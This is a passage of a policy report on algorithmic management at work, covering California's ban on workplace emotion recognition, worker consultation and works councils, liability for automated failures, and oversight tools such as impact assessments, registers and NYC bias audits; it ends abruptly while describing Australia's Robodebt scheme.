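Some employers want software to detect how their staff feel, for example from a call-centre agent's tone of voice. California banned this in AB 1883, which Governor Newsom signed on the same day as SB 947, according to Xinhua. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a person's emotional state, or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of nervous system activity. The law sets no start date, so it should apply from 1 January 2027. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* gives this as the usual date for California laws signed the year before.

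The law does not prohibit the use of a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". A trucking company might rely on this exception to defend a camera that monitors drivers' faces for signs of anger or exhaustion, and a court may have to decide how far the exception goes. The law also exempts some aircraft, space and defence work. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500.

Earlier drafts, included in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would also have restricted facial recognition, barred employers from inferring a worker's religion, disability or involvement in legally protected activities, and allowed workers to sue. The enacted law lets employers track location, idle time and speed, although tracking people's movements has the clearest link with poor working conditions in the European surveys. AIM-WORK did not cover emotion recognition, so its data cannot show how common the practice is or what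 harm it does.

A ban can be justified without evidence of strain, however. People can object to an employer reading their feelings even if it does not make them ill, and a system that mistakes concentration for anger could damage someone's career. The EU has had a similar ban since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Such rules are rare in the US. Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, said that employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management was still "the wild west" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

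### Putting wellbeing into the schedule

Bans and minimum standards rule out the worst schedules, but the software still chooses the cheapest of those that remain. Employers can also have it take strain into account. *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the harm comes from what employers set the software to optimise. Workers could enter the hours they want, the colleagues they like to work with and the rest they need, and the software would weigh these against the cost of labour. CEPS notes that existing systems in healthcare, education and business already include goals of this kind. Employers would still have to check separately whether workers are healthier, because a better score in the software doesn't show that they are.

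Suppose a hospital ward's software is comparing two rosters. Schedule A costs 100 and has a strain score of 8, while schedule B costs 104 and has a strain score of 3. The software picks the schedule with the lowest value of

cost + w × strain

where w is the weight on a unit of strain. A comes to 100 + 8w and B to 104 + 3w. B is better when 5w is greater than 4, so the software chooses B if w is above 0.8. If costs are in thousands of euros a month, choosing B means that the hospital will pay at least €800 a month to remove one unit of strain.

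No formula can determine whether €800 is the right price. If a software vendor leaves w at zero, the ward will always get schedule A, and its managers may never learn that B existed. A finance director and a night nurse would probably choose different weights. CEPS wants workers' representatives to help assess how such systems balance strain against cost. FEPS, a Brussels foundation, reports fewer harms where employees had influence in the Norwegian part of a Nordic survey.

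The software may also overestimate the cost of wellbeing because it leaves out some of the financial benefits. If schedule B would save 3 in sick pay and recruitment, its real cost is 101, and it becomes the better choice at any weight above 0.2. The Gap stores sold more with stable schedules, so they may not have faced this trade-off.

The weight means nothing until someone defines a unit of strain. If the hospital changed its scale so that the scores were 16 and 6, the threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the rosters were the same. The simplest measure counts features of a roster that research has linked to poor sleep or stress, such as quick returns and late changes. Staff can check a count like that, but the software will reduce only what it counts. If the score includes night shifts but not split shifts, the ward may get fewer nights and a lot of split shifts, which leave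 a long gap in the middle of the day.

Staff surveys would reveal the split shifts. But people may exaggerate their strain if they know their answers affect their roster, or hide it if they fear a manager will see what they wrote. Sick leave is harder to fake, but it reveals the harm too late to prevent it. Employers in California could not avoid these problems by using AI to estimate stress from faces or voices, because AB 1883 generally forbids it.

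A total also doesn't show how the strain is distributed among staff. A score of 8 could mean one unit for each of eight nurses or all eight units for one nurse, and the formula treats these rosters as equal. The hospital could prevent this by setting a maximum strain for each person and having the software weigh cost against strain only among rosters that stay within it.

Limits and weights can lead to different choices even when the scores are the same. If we add a schedule C with a cost of 103 and a strain of 5, the formula never picks it, because A is better at any weight below 0.8, B is better at any weight above 0.8, and both beat C at 0.8. But if the hospital asks the software for the cheapest schedule with strain no higher than 5, it will choose C, which costs 1 less than B but puts 2 more units of strain on staff. If the hospital also wants to reduce strain below the limit whenever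 that costs little, it needs a weight as well.

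## Does giving workers a say protect them without losing the efficiency gain?

If nurses have a say in how a hospital's scheduling software balances strain against cost, they could get rosters that are easier to live with. But negotiations take time, and the hospital may fear losing the savings it bought the software for.

### From notice to approval

The table applies five ways of giving workers a say, from weakest to strongest, to a ward where managers have priced a unit of strain at €500 a month. At that price, the software always picks the cheaper, more tiring roster.

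| Form of voice | What it lets staff do | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Find out that the system exists | Nurses learn that the price is €500 |
| Consultation | Give an opinion before the employer decides | Nurses argue for €900, and managers may refuse |
| Joint design | Help choose the settings | Nurses test draft rosters and add split shifts to the strain score |
| Collective agreement | Enforce terms that both sides have signed | Managers may not go below €900 while the agreement lasts |
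| Co-determination | Withhold approval | The software cannot start until staff representatives agree or an arbitrator rules |

This order reflects legal power, not necessarily usefulness. Nurses who test draft rosters may improve them more than a council that can only accept or reject the finished product. Even notice matters, because people cannot negotiate over software they don't know about. In a survey described in UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, 34% of respondents, most of them in European technology and telecoms firms, did not know whether their workplace was introducing such tools.

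Employers can also talk to staff directly, without a union or works council. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues argue that direct talks cannot replace elected representatives, who are legally entitled to information and protected against dismissal. A nurse on a temporary contract, for example, may not want to tell a manager that the new roster is unsafe.

In the OECD's 2024 survey of mid-level managers, 63% of firms reported consulting staff. But TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that these firms mainly consulted managers. Some respondents may have been describing their own involvement. The 63% is therefore weak evidence of how many firms asked the nurses, drivers or clerks who work under the software.

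### What a German works council can block

German works councils have unusually strong rights over technology. An employer needs the council's approval to introduce any system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer does not plan to use it that way. The council must also agree to when shifts start and end, including when software draws up the roster. If an employer goes ahead without approval, the council can ask a court to stop it.

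When an employer and its works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can therefore delay a system and win conditions on its use, but cannot always block it permanently.

The Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021 requires employers to tell the works council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes, and to discuss those plans with it. A council that has to assess an AI system can call in an outside expert at the employer's cost without first proving that it needs one, although the council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee. The Act also confirms that guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss need the council's consent even if AI helped to write them.

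The Act did not give works councils a general veto over AI. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court ruled that a company could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the works council's approval, because the company could not see the data about their use. Software that ranks patients will usually need approval, since it records what each member of staff does with it. Because the council's power comes from that record, it can more easily restrict who sees a nurse's overrides than object that the ranking puts the wrong patients first.

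Many workers have no works council. In the private sector, a council exists only if employees elect one, while public and church-run hospitals have similar bodies under separate laws. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* reports that, according to three regional labour courts, elections can be challenged at workplaces run by apps with no human management on site. Algorithmic management has gone furthest in these workplaces, and staff there may have to rely on a council elected elsewhere in the company.

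Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview for employers, recommends checking early whether a project needs the council's involvement. A company that discovers this need only after buying the software may have to pay for a product it cannot yet use.

### An experiment in three German firms

The most direct test of whether consultation can help both firms and workers is a small laboratory experiment. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez (2025) worked with employees of three German manufacturing firms and a simulated algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the system and agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the firm's productivity gains and made the jobs better.

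This is encouraging, but the gains were only what the participants expected. Nobody ran the agreed design on a real production line for a year to measure output and sick days. People may also compromise more easily in a simulation than over their own pay and targets. All three firms were in Germany, where managers and works councils are used to negotiating. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in more industries and countries.

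Giving workers a say can protect them and keep most of the efficiency gain when the practices they object to contribute little to it. In an invented example, a factory's software raises output by 10%. Nine points come from delivering parts in the right order and one from a countdown clock that hurries the assemblers, who hate the clock but do not mind the rest. If managers learn this through consultation and remove the clock, they keep nine-tenths of the gain. If the clock instead produced nine of the ten points, consultation would only reveal a conflict, because removing the clock would sacrifice most of the gain and keeping it would leave the assemblers under the same pressure.

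Surveys also link consultation with better results for workers. Lane, Williams and Broecke, in *The impact of AI on the workplace*, found this among employers and workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. But firms that consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, which could explain the link.

### Influence and strain in the Nordic countries

The largest study of how workers' influence changes their experience of algorithmic management is a survey of union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In *Computer in command*, Jensen, Oosterwijk and Nørgaard (2024) analysed answers from 6,769 people, mainly in warehouses and customer service, where the researchers expected algorithmic management to be common. About three-quarters thought or knew that their workplace used at least one of eight forms of it, such as allocating tasks, tracking breaks or measuring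 speed.

The researchers scored each person from 0 (certain that their workplace used none of these forms) to 1 (certain that it used all those they were asked about). They also scored six outcomes from 0 to 1. A separate influence score combined answers to two questions, one about how much say employees had in company decisions that affected their work and one about how far the company involved them when it introduced new computer systems.

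The table's second column gives the predicted outcome at each end of the software scale, adjusted for factors such as pay, age, sector and country. The last two columns give the change from one end to the other for people with the least and the most influence.

| Outcome | No algorithmic management → maximum | Change with least influence | Change with most influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.82 → 0.61 | −0.25 | +0.06 |
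| Trust between staff and managers | 0.76 → 0.55 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Job satisfaction and motivation | 0.81 → 0.70 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| Workload | 0.39 → 0.56 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| Stress | 0.35 → 0.58 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Job insecurity | 0.14 → 0.33 | +0.15 | +0.19 |

Among workers with the most influence, algorithmic management had no significant link with autonomy, trust or job satisfaction. It was still associated with more stress and insecurity, and probably a heavier workload. This may be because consultation changes how managers use the software but not how much work they expect. For example, a warehouse worker might help choose the order of tasks but still have to pick 300 items an hour.

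Strong employee influence might reduce stress considerably or not at all. Jensen and colleagues conclude that stress, workload and job insecurity rise whatever influence employees have, but the estimated rise in stress was about half as large among people with the most influence. There were so few of these people that the difference could be due to chance. Half the respondents scored 0.25 or less on the influence scale, which runs from 0 to 1.

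The pattern was similar but weaker for workers whose managers explained their decisions clearly. Where managers explained nothing, autonomy fell by 0.28, trust fell by 0.19 and stress rose by 0.22. Where managers always explained their decisions, autonomy fell by 0.07, trust fell by 0.09 and stress rose by 0.18. The survey asked about decisions in general, so the result may reflect good management as much as openness about software.

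The respondents' own views fit these results. Among people exposed to at least five forms, 56% said the software made them more stressed and 19% disagreed. Among everyone exposed to it, 38% agreed and 35% disagreed.

Only 15.3% of the people invited took part, and unhappy members may have been more likely to respond. Jensen and colleagues adjusted for differences in age and sex between respondents and non-respondents, which hardly changed the results, but they could not adjust for unhappiness. They also acknowledge that the survey cannot prove cause and effect. A company that listens to its staff may choose gentler software. A person with a say in decisions about "the way you do your job" is also likely to report high autonomy whatever software the company uses.

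The influence score does not measure works councils or union agreements either. A worker without any legal rights could score high because of a friendly supervisor, and one with a distant works council could score low.

### Does representation keep monitoring out?

European workplaces with employee representation seem more likely to monitor performance with data analytics than those without it, although employers may expect representatives to obstruct monitoring. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a 2019 survey of more than 21,000 workplaces in 28 countries.

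Their economic model offers an explanation. An employer introduces digital monitoring if profit with it is at least as high as profit without it:

Π(1, E) − Π(0, E) ≥ 0

Here Π is profit, the first number is 1 with monitoring and 0 without, and E is 1 with employee representation and 0 without. Monitoring costs money, but it can help managers organise work better. It also makes slow workers easier to catch and dismiss, which pushes everyone to work harder. However, people who resent being watched may become less committed and do less work.

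Representation changes the last two effects. Representatives limit how the employer can use monitoring data to punish staff, so the employer gains less from fear of dismissal, but staff who trust those limits resent the monitoring less. The numbers below are invented.

| Effect of monitoring on profit | Without representation | With representation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the system | −2 | −2 |
| Better organised work | +4 | +4 |
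| Fear of dismissal | +5 | +2 |
| Lost commitment | −8 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

In this example, the employer introduces monitoring only if the workplace has representation. If staff did not mind being watched, the loss of commitment would be close to zero in both columns, and representation would make monitoring less profitable. In the model, representation can therefore make monitoring either more or less profitable, and we would need data to know which is more common.

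Larger workplaces are more likely to have both representatives and monitoring software, so simply comparing workplaces with and without representatives could mislead. Burdin and colleagues therefore also used the legal size thresholds for representation. For example, if staff gain the right to a representative body at 50 employees, workplaces with 48 and 52 employees should be similar in most other ways. Monitoring was again more common where the law encouraged representation. This is stronger evidence than the simple comparison, although other legal duties can begin at the same size.

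The finding weakens the idea that works councils explain why European firms use less management software than American ones. But Burdin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Genz and others in which German works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except at plants where many people did physically demanding work.

More monitoring does not necessarily benefit employees. The European data do not show whether monitored staff were healthier or more productive with representation than without it. A critic could say that representatives merely made surveillance acceptable. How much they help employees depends on the limits they obtain in return for accepting it.

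Employers worry about staff resistance. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that the most common reason firms gave for not using algorithmic management tools was cost. Staff resistance came second in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Japan. In the United States, where fewer workers have representatives, a lack of skills came second.

### Agreements in call centres

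Greco (2023), in *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*, describes a study by Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady of call centres at two similar telecoms companies, one German and one Norwegian. In Germany, the works council negotiated general rules for digital tools. Management had to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out its plans for the next two years. Management also agreed to use AI to improve the working environment while protecting employees' privacy.

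The Norwegian company introduced AI software that increased surveillance, along with a system that could record workers' screens. When talks failed, the union complained to the national data protection authority, which ruled the monitoring illegal. The ruling led management to resume negotiations. This route is slower and starts after the harm has begun. But Doellgast told Greco that Norway's data protection laws cover every worker, whereas many Germans have a weak works council or no collective agreement.

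*Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) compares negotiations on five continents for the International Labour Organization. It concludes that negotiations achieve more where employers cannot easily avoid them by outsourcing the work, where the law supports collective representation and where unions include the most insecure workers. A call centre has little reason to compromise if it can quickly move jobs to a subcontractor that the agreement would not cover.

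These studies describe what the two sides agreed and why, but they do not measure whether call-centre agents were less stressed afterwards or whether the companies kept their savings.

### A good agreement that left workers out

At a German logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, worker representatives won strong protections, but the workforce still lost influence. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) follows the company as it introduces a system that records workers' movements through wearable and fixed sensors. Software sorts the data into categories such as walking, bending and lifting, then maps delays and awkward movements.

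The works council first allowed a pilot at four sites. It then signed an agreement that made participation voluntary and the data anonymous, and barred the company from measuring anyone during breaks or monitoring individuals. Managers also promised no job cuts. These limits mattered because the software was technically capable of watching people in real time.

Each round of measurement lasted two weeks. Engineers first asked workers about faulty machines, long waits and uncomfortable workstations. Workers had some power at this stage because the company needed their cooperation. Engineers reported that distrustful workers sometimes left off their sensors or deliberately slowed down, which ruined the data. Some workers called themselves "lab rats". Workers cooperated mainly because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, not because they understood what the measurements were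 for.

Once the company had the data, head office no longer relied on warehouse workers to know how the work was done. Engineers, data scientists and local managers interpreted the results and decided on changes, such as new packing machines, shorter walking routes and shelves that required less bending. The company held no workshops where workers could discuss the findings or suggest improvements.

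Some of these changes probably made the work easier on people's backs, but the researchers did not measure strain or productivity, and a study of one company cannot show how common the pattern is. Krzywdzinski and colleagues still consider rights like Germany's necessary for worker-friendly systems. They advise representatives to negotiate over who analyses the data as well as who may collect it. The works council could, for example, have asked for two warehouse workers to attend every meeting where engineers discussed the results.

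### Nurses and other professionals

Some professions have already negotiated over AI. Under the 2023 agreement between Hollywood's writers and studios, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI and must tell writers if any material it gives them is AI-generated. These terms protect writers' control over their work but do not cover the pace of work or monitoring, which matter more on a hospital ward.

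No published study seems to have measured whether an agreement on algorithms reduced the workload of nurses, doctors or social workers, or improved their decisions. FEPS's *Algorithmic management in traditional workplaces* (2024) includes finance and journalism in Norway, but its case studies cannot separate the effect of an agreement from the effects of other conditions at the workplace. The Nordic survey covered Danish public-service staff and Norwegian finance workers, nearly half of whom thought or knew that their employer monitored their computer activity. But its main results on workers' influence combine these groups with warehouse and call-centre workers.

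Agreements for professionals would have to deal with a conflict that does not arise in warehouses. A hospital needs records of overrides to learn when staff are right to override the software, but a nurse who fears those records may stop doing so. Following the logistics company's rules, the hospital could pool the records by type of case and promise not to use them for discipline.

### Bargain over the design, or launch sooner?

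Aloisi and De Stefano argue that consultation usually comes too late. An employer that tells staff about a system shortly before installation has already chosen the product and signed the contract, so staff can do little more than complain. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want staff to bargain over whether to introduce a system, not just over its design. They also warn against relying on privacy law, because software can handle personal data legally and still set impossible targets.

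An experiment in three German firms is cited as evidence that participation need not reduce productivity, although it recorded only the participants' own judgements. The case for involving workers early does not depend on that experiment. Removing the countdown clock from the factory's software is easy at the design stage but may be difficult once the vendor has built the product around it.

Unions may also lack the expertise to bargain well. Desmarais (2025) reports that European unions are struggling to negotiate over these systems, which a quarter of workplaces already use to automate managers' decisions. The German right to an outside expert addresses this problem, but most workers elsewhere in Europe have no similar right.

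Employers worry about cost and delay. In *Algorithmic management at work* (2023), BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, raises concerns about the burden of regulation. It wants careful assessment of whether any new EU law is needed, and suggests a code of ethical principles instead. A code would be quicker to adopt and easier to adapt to a small firm, but staff could not enforce it.

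The sooner software becomes obsolete, the larger the share of its savings a delay uses up. Suppose a system would save €10,000 a month for five years. Six months of negotiations would cost the employer €60,000, a tenth of the savings. The employer would break even if the talks made the system about 11% more valuable over the remaining 54 months, perhaps because fewer people resigned or worked around it. If the system became obsolete after 18 months, the same talks would cost a third of the savings, and the system would have to become 50% more valuable for the employer to break even. Employers therefore have a stronger case against long negotiations over language models, which vendors replace often, than over a warehouse system that will run for a decade.

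This calculation includes only the employer's money. If the six months of talks prevent a roster that would have ruined nurses' sleep for five years, they may be worthwhile even if the hospital loses money.

Some negotiated arrangements reduce the delay. The German telecoms company's works council saw plans two years ahead, so talks could begin before a purchase became urgent. General rules, such as a ban on individual monitoring, can also cover new versions of a tool without another negotiation. A pilot like the logistics company's lets both sides see the software in use before they sign an agreement, as long as the council can still reject it when the pilot ends.

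## Who answers for the system as a whole?

Staff can help to shape a system, but somebody still has to answer for it when it fails, and the blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Blaming them protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed, bought and managed it.

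In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to recognise her, and Uber had set up the car so that its built-in emergency braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company. The driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. A person who serves as a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault, but can still take much more of the blame than their share of control would justify.

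Official rules can make it likely that the human operator is blamed. Elish explains that, under US aviation standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot counts as having failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and most of the blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the press reported the accidents. A few well-known accidents like these cannot show how often operators take the blame in offices and hospitals.

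### Who controls what

Suppose the caseworker at the family-support office had followed the ranking and given the appointment to family C, and the child in family F had ended up in hospital. Several people could have prevented that outcome.

| | What they decided | How they might answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Software vendor | To train the model on few families with short records | A claim over a defective product or a broken contract |
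| Agency's director | To rank every family, however little the database held on it | A lawsuit against the agency, which usually also pays for its staff's negligence |
| Team manager | To allow ten minutes per referral | Internal discipline, rarely a lawsuit |
| Caseworker | To follow the ranking despite the nurse's warning | Discipline, a negligence claim or loss of a professional licence |

The caseworker's mistake is the easiest to prove, because the nurse's warning is in the file. To prove the vendor's mistake, the family would need the training data. A new EU directive on product liability makes this somewhat easier for products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and does not require the injured person to prove negligence. But it covers harm such as injury and damaged property, and does not cover the loss of a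 job or benefit.

Doctors often expect to carry the responsibility themselves. In interviews with ten physicians for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one said that a prescribing decision was "still 100% on me". Another worried about how a record of accepting or rejecting the AI's advice might affect a lawsuit.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

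Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers study liability by asking people to judge hypothetical cases. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. For *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

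| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Agreed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Disagreed | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, the AI's agreement with the doctor raised the US public's ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 but only 0.42 in 2023. Familiarity may have made people less impressed by AI, although the two samples came from different survey panels. German doctors were clearly more forgiving of an unusual dose if the AI had recommended it. For the standard dose, the AI's agreement made a smaller difference to their ratings, and that difference could be due to chance.

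A radiologist who disagrees with a correct AI can face greater legal risk. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 50% when the AI also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI found it. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI made mistakes.

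Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same research group then varied the radiologist's routine in a study with 282 participants. The AI had again found the bleeding. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. The share fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, even though the patient suffered the same harm.

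A hospital usually decides how often radiologists read a scan, and that decision can change how much blame they risk. The experiments also suggest that fear of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI against their own judgement, which conflicts with their right to overrule it and may lead to unnecessary scans for patients. However, participants read a short case with no opposing experts and no discussion among jurors, so the percentages do not predict real verdicts.

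### Justify the algorithm, then ask the public

Green wants to move responsibility from the people who operate an algorithm to the leaders who chose it. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Supervisors disciplined the detective, but Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible.

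Under Green's alternative, institutional oversight, an agency would need to pass two stages before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, starting with a written justification. Some uses, including police facial recognition in Green's view, would be off limits however accurate the software was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. An algorithm that performed well in tests could make most decisions that need little discretion. If the algorithm was unreliable and the decision needed a lot of discretion, people would decide alone. In other cases, people would decide alone unless the agency had good evidence that the algorithm improved their decisions.

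The justification would also have to show that the proposed human oversight works. Green suggests testing it with members of the public, then with the staff who will use the system, and monitoring overrides after launch. The family-support office would have to show that its caseworkers chose better with the ranking than without it. None of the policies in Green's survey required such a test.

In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed their reports in public and voted.

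An obvious objection to reviewing tools before use is that it delays good ones. Suppose a good tool prevents ten family crises a month, while a bad one causes ten a month and runs for three years before anyone notices. A six-month review leads to 60 more crises if the tool is good, and prevents 360 if the tool is bad and the review stops it. A review that catches every bad tool is therefore worthwhile if more than one proposed tool in seven is bad. If it catches only half of the bad tools, it is worthwhile if more than one in four is bad.

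Many agencies may lack the skill to catch bad tools. Government Technology reports that an audit of New York State's agencies found "insufficient central guidance and oversight" of their AI. But a test of oversight can be small. To test whether a new screen raises the share of errors that caseworkers catch from 40% to 60%, an agency would need roughly 100 planted errors in each of two groups. Ten caseworkers per group could review ten errors each, mixed in with ordinary cases, in a day or two.

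The hardest problem is that an agency may write its justification after it has chosen the product. Officials who have signed a contract have little reason to look for evidence against the product, and a council that reads only their report may approve whatever they propose. Green's second stage therefore needs someone outside the agency with access to the test results and the time to check them.

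### Canada's impact assessments

Canada has required federal departments to assess automated decision systems since 2020. Before launching a system, a department answers an online questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and effects. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. From Level II upwards, outside or in-house experts must review the system, and the department must publish the results of its assessment. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

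The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so its own promises affect how strict the rules will be. A system that scores 54% of the maximum belongs in Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for precautions, such as consulting people and checking data quality, the rules deduct 15% from the score. The system then drops to Level II, where software may decide alone. This rewards precautions, but it can also remove the human decision because of precautions that don't work in practice.

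Coverage appears patchy. In 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University listed about 300 uses of automated tools in Canadian government, when the official portal held fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those tools probably did not need an assessment because they did not help make decisions about people. But outsiders cannot easily tell which tools were exempt and which should have been assessed but were not. There is little evidence on how often an assessment has led a department to change or abandon a system.

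### Public registers

A register is a public list of the algorithms an organisation uses, usually with each one's purpose, data and a contact. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched theirs in 2020. Journalists, unions and claimants can use a register to see which tools to ask about, but it does not prevent harm by itself.

Registers tend to be incomplete because agencies decide what to report. The UK made entries compulsory for central government departments in 2024, yet Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 entries in January 2025. In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found missing or inaccurate data in the lists of 15 of 20 federal agencies. New York City's list reached a record length in March 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). That list also relies on agencies to report their own tools, so its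 growth may reflect better reporting, more algorithms or both.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on independent auditors. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

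Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators often treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

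Few employers have published audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 of them, about 5%, and notices from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

However, the share of employers breaking the law may be much lower than 95%, because some use no such tool and others can decide that the law does not cover theirs. The law applies if, for example, the software's score counts for more than any other factor. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each is covered, but one that weights all three equally can generally claim to be exempt, even if it uses the same software. *Null Compliance* takes its name from this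 uncertainty, since nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit was required.

The published audits look reassuring, perhaps partly because employers with poor results chose not to publish theirs, since an audit can provide evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked data on candidates' sex or race. In the example above, suppose another 20 women had left the question about sex blank and none had advanced. The women's true selection rate would be 40 in 120, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

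City officials did little to find violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, and rejected candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer used.

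The city agency has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the agency also has more money, more staff and a commissioner known for tough enforcement. More inspections could reveal hidden tools, but the law would still let employers avoid an audit by changing how much weight they say they give a score.

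### Federal rules and the power to switch off

US federal agencies face stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. A White House memorandum of April 2025 gave agencies a year to begin testing such systems before use, writing impact assessments, training operators, monitoring results and giving people a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using any system that does not comply. However, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the independent reviewer of the assessment may work for the same agency. The requirements have applied in full only since April 2026, so there is not yet good evidence on how often agencies switch systems off.

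Hospitals provide better evidence of why monitoring matters. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from the software company Epic on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model was meant to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. This was far worse than Epic's own figures had suggested. Tests done elsewhere before purchase had not shown how the model would perform in Michigan.

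When COVID-19 changed a hospital's mix of patients in spring 2020, a clinical AI model there began producing many false alerts. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) report that the hospital's committee for clinical AI quickly switched it off. The committee could act because it had both the figures on the model's performance and the authority to suspend it. A body that can only recommend a suspension may have to wait for the manager who bought the system to agree.

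The EU's AI Act will require employers and other users to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For software used in employment, this duty will apply from December 2027. Employers will still have to notice the danger, and a manager whose bonus depends on the system may be slow to do so.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and it failed even though many people inside government knew what was wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on a person's fortnightly income, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for the year. The software divided that total evenly across the year and compared the result with what the person had declared.

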